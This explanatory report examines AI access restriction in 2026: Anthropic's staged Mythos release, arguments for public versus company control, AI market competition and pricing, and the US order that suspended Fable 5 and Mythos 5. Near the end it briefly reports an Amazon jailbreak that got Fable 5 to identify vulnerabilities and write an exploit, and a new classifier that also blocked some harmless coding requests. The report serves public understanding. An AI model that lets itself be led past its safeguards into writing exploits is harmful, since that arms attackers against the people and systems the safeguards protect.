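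Many critics doubt that safety is the companies' real reason for restricting access. Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accuses a few leading companies of promoting the story that open models are dangerous and their own products keep everyone safe.

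Anthropic replies that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Software companies normally wait about 90 days before publishing such details for the same reason. This is a good argument for a delay, but in the meantime outsiders can't fully check the claims that justify the restriction. They do have some evidence from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. That result makes Schneier's flat denial hard to accept.

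Anthropic's choice of partners doesn't show whether its motive was safety or commercial advantage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all on its first list, and all supply it with computing power or chips. But they also make software and hardware that billions of people depend on, so a list drawn up purely for safety would probably include them. Google also competes directly with Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't simply trying to hold back its rivals.

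A restriction made in good faith can still leave people exposed. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, no more than about one in a thousand had access.

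Supporters of staged release can reply that patches protect people who have no access to the model. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people, so it had chosen partners whose repairs would each protect many users. Those repairs don't help a hospital with a booking system that a local contractor wrote in 2009, because no partner has any reason to look at that code.

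OpenAI admitted in August that too many defenders still lacked access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) offered a partial solution, in which approved security companies and consultancies use the models on their customers' behalf. The hospital could then hire one of these firms to examine its booking system. It would get the protection without qualifying for access itself, but it would depend on OpenAI to approve the firm and on the firm to accept it as a customer.

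### Why governments might decide instead

People who favour public authority can accept almost all of the safety case and still object to Anthropic choosing who gets access. When a company decides which banks and power suppliers may use the best available tool to search for security flaws, it is deciding who will be safer, and governments usually make decisions of that kind. Voters can remove a government, legislatures can question it and courts can overturn its orders, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors.

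Governments also have knowledge and powers that companies lack. Their intelligence agencies may know which systems a hostile state is preparing to attack. Governments can also require a water company to install a patch, and they can pay for protection that would never be profitable. Nuclear technology is a precedent. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission control over fissile material, and in 1954 it let private companies into nuclear power, but only with a licence.

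In 2026, by contrast, governments often sought access from companies. When Daybreak launched in May, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI about using its models to find vulnerabilities. In June, OpenAI announced that it had set up access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea in the past month. OpenAI had good reasons to agree, but these governments, responsible for the safety of hundreds of millions of people, still needed its permission.

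Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security", but they oppose putting all development into one government-led project. They think China would see such a US project as a bid for lasting dominance and might attack it. A government could instead set the rules for releasing dangerous models and let several private companies build them.

The companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest level of cyber access together with the US government, and it has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for projects like Glasswing. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity plan that resilience requires "working through democratic institutions and processes". Advocates of public authority want companies to be obliged to obey public decisions they dislike, and neither company's position creates that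 obligation.

The main objection is that elected officials can abuse a power they use in secret. Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, and an official who decides who can use a powerful model can reward supporters as easily as protect hospitals. Officials can also do damage without a corrupt motive. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, the White House barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which frustrated cybersecurity customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported.

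That episode also raises the question of which public a government represents. American voters can remove a president who misuses the power to restrict AI, but a German hospital that loses access has no vote in the United States. A company with customers in many countries may have more reason to consider the hospital's interests, if only because it wants the business. China has also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, but its citizens can't vote out the officials who would enforce them.

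Defenders of public authority can answer that these are arguments for better procedures. A court can order a government to explain itself, and a legislature can require it to publish its rules. An organisation that a private company refuses access usually has no comparable right. But public authority has this advantage only if the government acts under a law and gives reasons.

### What a justified restriction would look like

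A cautious company and a greedy one might choose the same first customers, so the rules for everyone else are better evidence of whether a restriction is justified. Published criteria let applicants see whether they qualify, and let journalists notice when a qualified applicant is refused while a favoured one gets in. In its first Glasswing announcement, Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted but gave no detailed test for joining. The US executive order gave no criteria for trusted partners either.

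Anthropic had become much more open by October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence applicants need at each of three levels. An independent researcher with a government ID can apply for the lowest level, which includes Mythos models, and should hear back in about two days. Testing firms that want to carry out authorised attacks can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw they found. Smaller firms without such proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. The highest level, for work on systems such as power grids, has no target time for a decision.

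Appeals are weaker, since a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days but Anthropic judges the new application too. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At the highest level, where the government takes part in the review, a rejected applicant may not know who objected. An outside reviewer who could see confidential evidence would be a stronger check on these decisions.

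A time limit would let outsiders see whether the restriction ends when its justification does. Z.ai gave a date, but Anthropic promised only to release models like Mythos generally once it had strong enough safeguards. That is reasonable if nobody knows how long the work will take, but Anthropic alone decides when the safeguards are strong enough. Its own forecast offers a rough check. If many rivals have comparable models by the middle of 2027, attackers will be able to use those instead, and withholding Mythos Preview will protect hardly anyone.

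By then, though, Anthropic will probably have a stronger model and the same argument for restricting it. Each restriction could be temporary and well justified, and the same few hundred organisations could still stay one model ahead of everyone else. To prevent that, a gatekeeper would have to reopen the list for each new model and let outsiders compete for early access.

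## Whether competition will keep AI cheap and widely available

Early access to a model is worth much less if a rival soon sells an equally good one to anybody. The people who worry least about AI gatekeepers expect rivals to keep doing this. They think a developer that overcharges its customers or turns them away loses them to a competitor.

### The case that the market will solve the problem

The industry's short history gives good reason to expect that competition will keep AI cheap and widely available. OpenAI had a clear lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular tests, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an essay from the economic research institute INET. OpenAI had meanwhile cut the cost of generating output by 92%. Exaggerating the competition would have weakened the essay's own warning that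 the market may become concentrated.

Some economists dispute the warning that a handful of dominant firms will control AI and stifle innovation. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calls it "mostly wrong", arguing that large companies can compete fiercely with one another and that only they can pay to develop the next model.

Open-weight models make it more likely that AI will stay cheap, because a developer can't raise the price of a model that its customers run themselves. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding jobs and other long tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled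 at the end of March. A token is a short piece of text, usually a bit less than a word.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the best closed model on a widely used index in September, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also published figures that hurt its case. Half of the developers it surveyed used both open and closed models, so many of them could probably move work from one to the other easily. If the newspaper in the invented case were one of these users, it could switch its search tool to a different model within days of the new filter.

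### How many developers the market can support

Competition lasts only if enough companies can afford to stay in the market. AI developers spend heavily on training before they have any customers, while answering one more question costs them little. A simple economic model dating back to the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot shows how high upfront costs limit the number of companies.

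Suppose several developers sell the same product at a price P = a − bQ, where Q is the total amount they sell, a is the price at which nobody would buy anything, and b is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each developer pays c for each unit it supplies, plus a fixed cost F for training. Each chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

With n developers, each one sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units. The markup, which is the price minus the unit cost c, comes to (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives what each developer earns before it pays for training, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New developers keep entering until these earnings only just cover F, so the number that can break even is

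n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

Suppose a − c is 10 and b is 1. If training costs 4, the market supports 10/2 − 1 = 4 developers. Each sells 2 units at a markup of 2 and earns 4, which exactly covers training. If training costs 11.1, the market supports only two developers, and each sells 3.3 units at a markup of 3.3. Buyers pay a markup two-thirds higher and get 6.7 units in total instead of 8. Neither developer makes a profit after paying for training, so a high markup doesn't prove that developers are making large profits.

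Rising training costs need not reduce the number of developers, because the market may grow too. If four times as many people want to buy, b falls to a quarter of its value, and the market can still support four developers when training costs 16 instead of 4. INET's 2024 essay put growth in the computing power used for frontier models at about fourfold a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. These figures don't suggest that training costs have grown faster than the market, but the comparison is crude, since Anthropic probably took some of those sales from rivals and computing power is only one part of the cost.

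Developers might also compete more aggressively than Cournot assumed. If they sell identical products and keep undercutting one another, the price falls to c and nobody recovers the cost of training. In the example, each of the four would lose 4. INET described the market of 2024 in roughly these terms and cited observers who thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Buyers benefit from such a price war, but it can drive most of the sellers out of the market.

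Cournot's model leaves out three things that matter for gatekeeping. The first is that AI models differ in what they can do, whereas Cournot's model assumes identical products. If only one developer's model can do a task, that developer has a monopoly on the task until a rival catches up. In the example, a monopolist would charge a markup of 5.

The model also assumes that customers can switch for free. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that providers of closed models lock in developers, whose applications come to depend on the details of one company's system. When OpenAI changed the way programs connected to GPT-3.5, developers had to make costly changes to hundreds of applications. Suppose the start-up in the invented case checks 100,000 contracts a year and would have to spend $50,000 to rebuild its contract checker around another model. Its provider could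 charge up to 50 cents more per contract than a rival before the start-up could recover the cost of switching within a year.

Finally, everyone in Cournot's model pays the same price. A real provider can charge a bank more than a university, which may widen access, or give a discount to a company it wants as an ally. The number of developers the market supports therefore doesn't show whether the start-up is paying twice as much as its competitor.

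### Which layers are concentrated

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score.

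Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used this index to compare the layers of the AI supply chain, from the models down to the minerals in the chips.

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies or countries |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
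| Gallium production (by country) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

AI model providers get most of the public attention, but theirs is the least concentrated layer of the industry. Use of frontier models is spread across about a dozen providers, while a single company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current AI chips need, and only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

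Akimitsu argues that the danger of such high concentration is a loss of supply rather than high prices. If packaging made up 2% of the cost of an AI service, doubling its price would add only 2% to the total, but without packaging there would be no chips. Competition law offers little help because the most concentrated layers are in foreign countries or controlled by states. Governments instead fight over them with export controls and subsidies.

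Some customers have less choice than the low score for models suggests. Akimitsu warns that a concentration figure misleads when it covers products that can't replace one another, and a dozen providers of frontier models don't all offer the same thing. If only three companies, with equal shares, sold a model good enough to find flaws in hospital equipment, the market for that job would score 3,333. The September ranking in Mozilla's report had four closed models at the top and four open-weight models just below. A customer content with any of the eight has plenty of choice, but one who needs the very best has much less.

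A low score can also hide a small group of powerful companies. Three firms control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings, yet the cloud layer scores well below the official threshold. Some of those firms also develop models and invest in other developers, which the index doesn't measure because it treats each layer separately.

### Cheap old models and expensive new ones

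"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to the price of a fixed capability, such as passing a particular exam, or to the price of the best model on sale, which keeps improving and so represents the newest capability.

The cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports on research by Epoch AI, which tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

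The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest at first, dropping by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, gatekeepers have some control over price, but they lose it quickly.

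Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what businesses pay. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so a subsidy may explain part of the decline. Another reader pointed out that the total cost of real work includes failed attempts and the people who check the results, and expected that total to fall more slowly. Both objections are reasonable. But a subsidy would have to be enormous to explain a 725-fold drop, so much of the drop must come from better technology.

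Prices for the newest models have fallen far more slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page listed Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and $50 per million tokens of output. The next version cost the same. In November, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The list price of Anthropic's best generally available model fell by 20% in five months. At Epoch AI's average rate, the price of a fixed level of capability would have fallen by about 65% over the same period.

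Customers also got a better model for the lower price, but anyone who always needs the best model still pays far more than other users. The median price among comparable models was $2 for input and $10 for output, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The price per token also understates the difference, because Fable 5.2 at its highest setting wrote almost four times as much text as the median model to complete the company's tests. It cost $26.54 per task, more than any of the other 72 models in the comparison. A laboratory that gave it a hundred such tasks a day would spend nearly $1 million a year.

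Anthropic's Opus model costs half as much as its Fable model, and a faster mode of Fable costs twice the standard price (Vonk 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Processing that stays within the United States costs 10% extra. Flat-fee subscribers get limited use, although competition has made providers more generous. Cloutier and colleagues describe providers handing out "usage resets", which restore a customer's allowance early.

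Anthropic's most restricted level of access, Mythos 5.2, has the same list price per token as Fable 5.2. It is the same model with looser safeguards, but customers have to pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes to get it. Like the staged releases of earlier models, this limits access by permission instead of price. Rivals could therefore lower their prices without giving rejected applicants the access they applied for.

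Buying through another company doesn't save much either. The day after Fable 5.2 was released, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all listed it at Anthropic's own price, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Large customers may negotiate discounts, but the four sellers don't appear to compete on list price, so real price competition has to come from a different model.

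The premium matters most to customers who are competing against others. Lower prices do little to help a law firm if its opponent at trial has the newest model and it does not. Many of the uses that critics of gatekeepers worry about are also competitive, including investigative journalism, cybersecurity and building start-ups.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Firms can charge a premium for the newest capability only until a substitute is available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to provide one. For each important open-weight release, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed to compare models over time.

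Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a user who cannot or does not want to run a Chinese model has to wait about three months longer.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier shows no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Mozilla puts the average at about four months. Open-weight developers have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but haven't overtaken it.

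Most customers can wait a few months for a comparable open-weight model, which limits how much a gatekeeper can charge them. But Raschka compared only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so open-weight models could trail the best system inside a leading company by much more than 93 days.

A single score also hides large differences between tasks. In expert office work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of comparisons. The gap was far wider in a test of finding several facts in a very long text, where a closed Google model scored 89% and an open-weight DeepSeek model scored 41%. The newspaper in the invented case would notice that gap because it searches through thousands of pages of government records.

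Users who run an open-weight model independently give up even more performance. Mozilla reports that on Artificial Analysis' index, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Developers in Mozilla's survey were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open-weight models into a finished product. Many complained about the cost of computers and the difficulty of maintenance.

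These problems may explain why cheap open-weight models have not taken over. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. But Mozilla's more recent figures show that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. OpenRouter, however, attracts people who like to compare and switch models, and its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

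Closed developers can also compete with open-weight rivals on price. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies also keep reducing the cost of any given level of performance. Customers who want last year's quality at a low price can often buy it from the same company that sells the best model. They save money, but that company can still close their accounts.

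Even the cheap alternatives can become more expensive. In August DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase that Mozilla recorded for an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can run them on other computers, so DeepSeek can't charge much more than it costs others to do that, but it could stop publishing new weights. Access to open models also depends on governments. The US government debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and its review of new models exempts them.

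### What Anthropic's loss shows

Anthropic's accounts seem at first sight to weaken the argument that the leading developers control prices, which would be easier to make if they earned huge profits. The company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its filing with the US securities regulator (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had made an operating profit in only one of its previous six quarters.

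The loss is weaker evidence of price competition than it seems. Anthropic attributed it mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts these short-term agreements at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

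The filing contains better evidence about prices. Price cuts that came with new models, together with discounts in customers' contracts, reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. So competitors probably put pressure on Anthropic's prices, but they were not forcing it to sell at cost. Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, was 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter.

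The filing also gives an idea of what it costs to stay at the frontier. Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with half of the total due before the end of 2030. That works out to roughly $105 billion a year for computing and infrastructure, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Few companies could persuade investors to accept such a risk.

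Some of this spending pays for answering customers' questions, which is part of c in Cournot's model. But a company that has signed a contract for computing power must pay for it whether or not anyone uses it. These contracts keep smaller rivals out while demand is strong, but if demand is weaker than expected, every developer with idle computers has a reason to cut prices to put them to use.

### Four ways the market could develop

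The evidence so far fits several futures. Gahntz (2026) describes four of them in *Who Wins AI?*, a study of what the AI market could mean for Europe. He asks how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| Future | Are general-purpose models interchangeable? | Capital needed to compete | Who gains most from AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build and distribute applications |
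| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Largely, but specialist models are not | Low | Companies with special data and knowledge of an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and the largest technology companies |

In Generic AI, named after medicines whose patents have expired, many companies can make a good model, and none can charge much more than its costs. In Brent Crude AI, models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. This future is closest to Cournot's example with high training costs. Specialized Frontiers would have separate leaders in many fields, perhaps one in chemistry and another in insurance. In Big AI, each generation of models needs more money, data and computing power than the last, and customers can't replace the best model with a cheaper one.

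In late 2026, the market for last year's capability looked like Generic AI, with a dozen companies selling it for very little, while the market for the newest capability was closer to Big AI. Gahntz's two questions suggest that this could change if progress slowed, because other developers would catch up and the best models would become interchangeable. It could also change if a new method made training much cheaper, because new companies could enter. A long period in which more computing power kept producing better models would have the opposite effect.

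Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify frontier developers' valuations. Anthropic reportedly sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in its public offering. If Gahntz is right, investors who paid that much would be betting that competition would fail. But a developer could also earn a lot from thin margins on enormous sales, so a high valuation doesn't prove that investors expect monopoly prices.

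All four futures carry a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the supply chain, and providers of chips and computing power do well in all of them. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can absorb short-term losses on AI products while earning money from the cloud computing that other developers buy. Cheap models could therefore leave much of the industry's power where it is. Control over customers could have the same effect, for instance if most people reached every AI service through one personal assistant.

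Gahntz wants governments to choose policies that would help in most of these futures. They could require different companies' systems to work together, make it cheaper to change cloud providers, buy from alternative suppliers, and attach conditions to public spending on AI. These measures would mainly reduce lock-in, which Cournot's model does not include, and would do little to lower the cost of training a frontier model.

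### What would happen in a bust

Price wars and huge spending commitments can also end in a crash. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Many American railroads went bankrupt in the 1890s after years of overbuilding, and financiers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems.

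Suppose demand drops in the earlier example, where four developers each pay 4 for training, so that a − c falls from 10 to 6. At first all four stay in the market and the markup falls from 2 to 1.2. Customers pay less, but each developer now loses about 2.6. Two of them eventually leave, and the markup returns to 2. If one of the survivors then buys the other, it rises to 3. A newcomer would at best break even against the remaining company, so it would have little reason to enter.

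Customers would pay the higher price only after the merger. This supports Wheeler's view that regulators have to act before the weak companies are up for sale. But a struggling developer might close if regulators blocked its sale, and its customers would lose a supplier either way. Regulators could favour a buyer from outside the industry, or require the seller to license its models to several companies.

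Past busts also left useful things behind, such as railway lines that new owners could buy cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* doubts that the public would benefit as widely this time, because the companies that own the infrastructure can keep the gains. The paper's one possible exception is open-weight models, which might survive a crash and support later innovation if regulation allows it. But without new releases these models would fall further behind, and users would still have to rent computers, perhaps from the companies that emerged strongest from the crash.

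### Which control over price is plausible

The evidence strongly suggests that a few companies could not keep ordinary AI expensive. They would have to stop costs from falling 13-fold a year and suppress open-weight models that trail their own by a few months. A bust could slow the fall in costs, but people would keep the model weights they already have.

The evidence is much stronger for a temporary premium on the newest capability. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, and Anthropic could charge four times the median price for its best model. For most customers, this is an ordinary cost of buying the latest product. But a premium that lasts three months and returns with every new model could permanently disadvantage customers who compete with richer rivals.

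Published figures can't show whether providers use prices to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic's filing confirms that some customers get discounts, but large buyers get discounts in most industries. A regulator with access to the contracts could compare what customers pay for similar amounts of the same service. If political allies regularly paid less and their orders didn't explain the difference, that would be good evidence of gatekeeping through price.

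A price increase would be the best test of market power. Suppose a leading developer raised the price of its newest model by half, although its costs had not changed, and tried to keep it there for a year. If customers left for rivals or open-weight models and the developer had to reverse the increase, the people who expect competition to keep prices down would be right. If most customers stayed and paid, neither the number of rivals nor the low price of older models would be protecting them.

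## How the US government gained a say over who gets new models

Customers can't use a model at any price if its developer isn't allowed to serve them, and in June 2026 this became a practical problem for people who rely on American AI. Within four weeks, the Trump administration ordered a voluntary review scheme for new models, made Anthropic withdraw two of its models, and asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold another from the public. Officials say companies still decide when to release their models, but critics think the companies now need permission.

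### The June executive order

The Trump administration took office promising not to interfere with the AI industry. It began to change course in April, when Anthropic warned officials about the hacking capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of technology and science advisers, later blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the alarm. Sacks complained that Amodei had in effect told Washington he had built a cyber weapon, but accepted that there was "some truth" in the warning, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

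Officials then argued for weeks about how strict the response should be. An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days with each new model. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks calling the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme along these lines. Officials run secret tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, then decides whether the model is skilled enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and the developer and government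 together choose which trusted partners get it early.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to those partners, not when it plans to sell it to everyone. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from using the order itself as the legal basis for a licence. A later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

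Much of the scheme remained undecided. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order did tell agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate", which could help the kinds of organisation that the first Glasswing list mostly left out.

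### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

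The order took effect at once, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address may show that a user is in Boston, but not that she is French. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, whom the government had not ordered it to cut off. It left its older models running.

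The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. A US official said the government acted because Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and Sacks claimed Amodei had rejected requests to fix it or halt the model, according to Digital Today. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which it did not think justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The accounts may be compatible. If Anthropic considered the flaw trivial, it would have had good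 reason to keep its best product available, which officials worried about the flaw would have seen as a refusal.

The available evidence supports Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. When the company repeated the Amazon experiment, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

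Officials may have worried about more than the flaws the report described. Fable 5 had the skills of Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and a small hole in those filters might have led to a larger one. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. However, the company pointed out that every developer's safeguards have this weakness, so the same standard could stop the whole industry from releasing new models.

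The Commerce Department decided quickly and with little outside scrutiny. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those sales are plainly exports, but it is less clear that an American company exports anything when its chatbot answers a question from a Canadian.

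US law treats some exchanges within the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague, this can count as a "deemed export" to China. But the rule covers only the release of the technology or source code itself, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a stretch to treat those answers as a release of the model.

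The Commerce Department's past positions also weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. That bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had the power.

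The government's best counterargument may rest on distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access to the model starts to resemble access to the technology behind it. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review compares model access to giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program, which is not a deemed export even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

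Another problem was that the letter applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking skills gave Commerce some basis for worrying about those services, but the firm knew of no precedent for a letter that applied so broadly.

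Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which made the case much less urgent but left the legal question open for the next model.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The exemption covered a list of organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff.

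The government first allowed the release of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and kept blocking Fable 5, which had more. This makes more sense if officials were judging who would use each model, and not only how dangerous it was. Mythos 5 would go to a short list of organisations that defend important systems, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

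Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that made significant advances in abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

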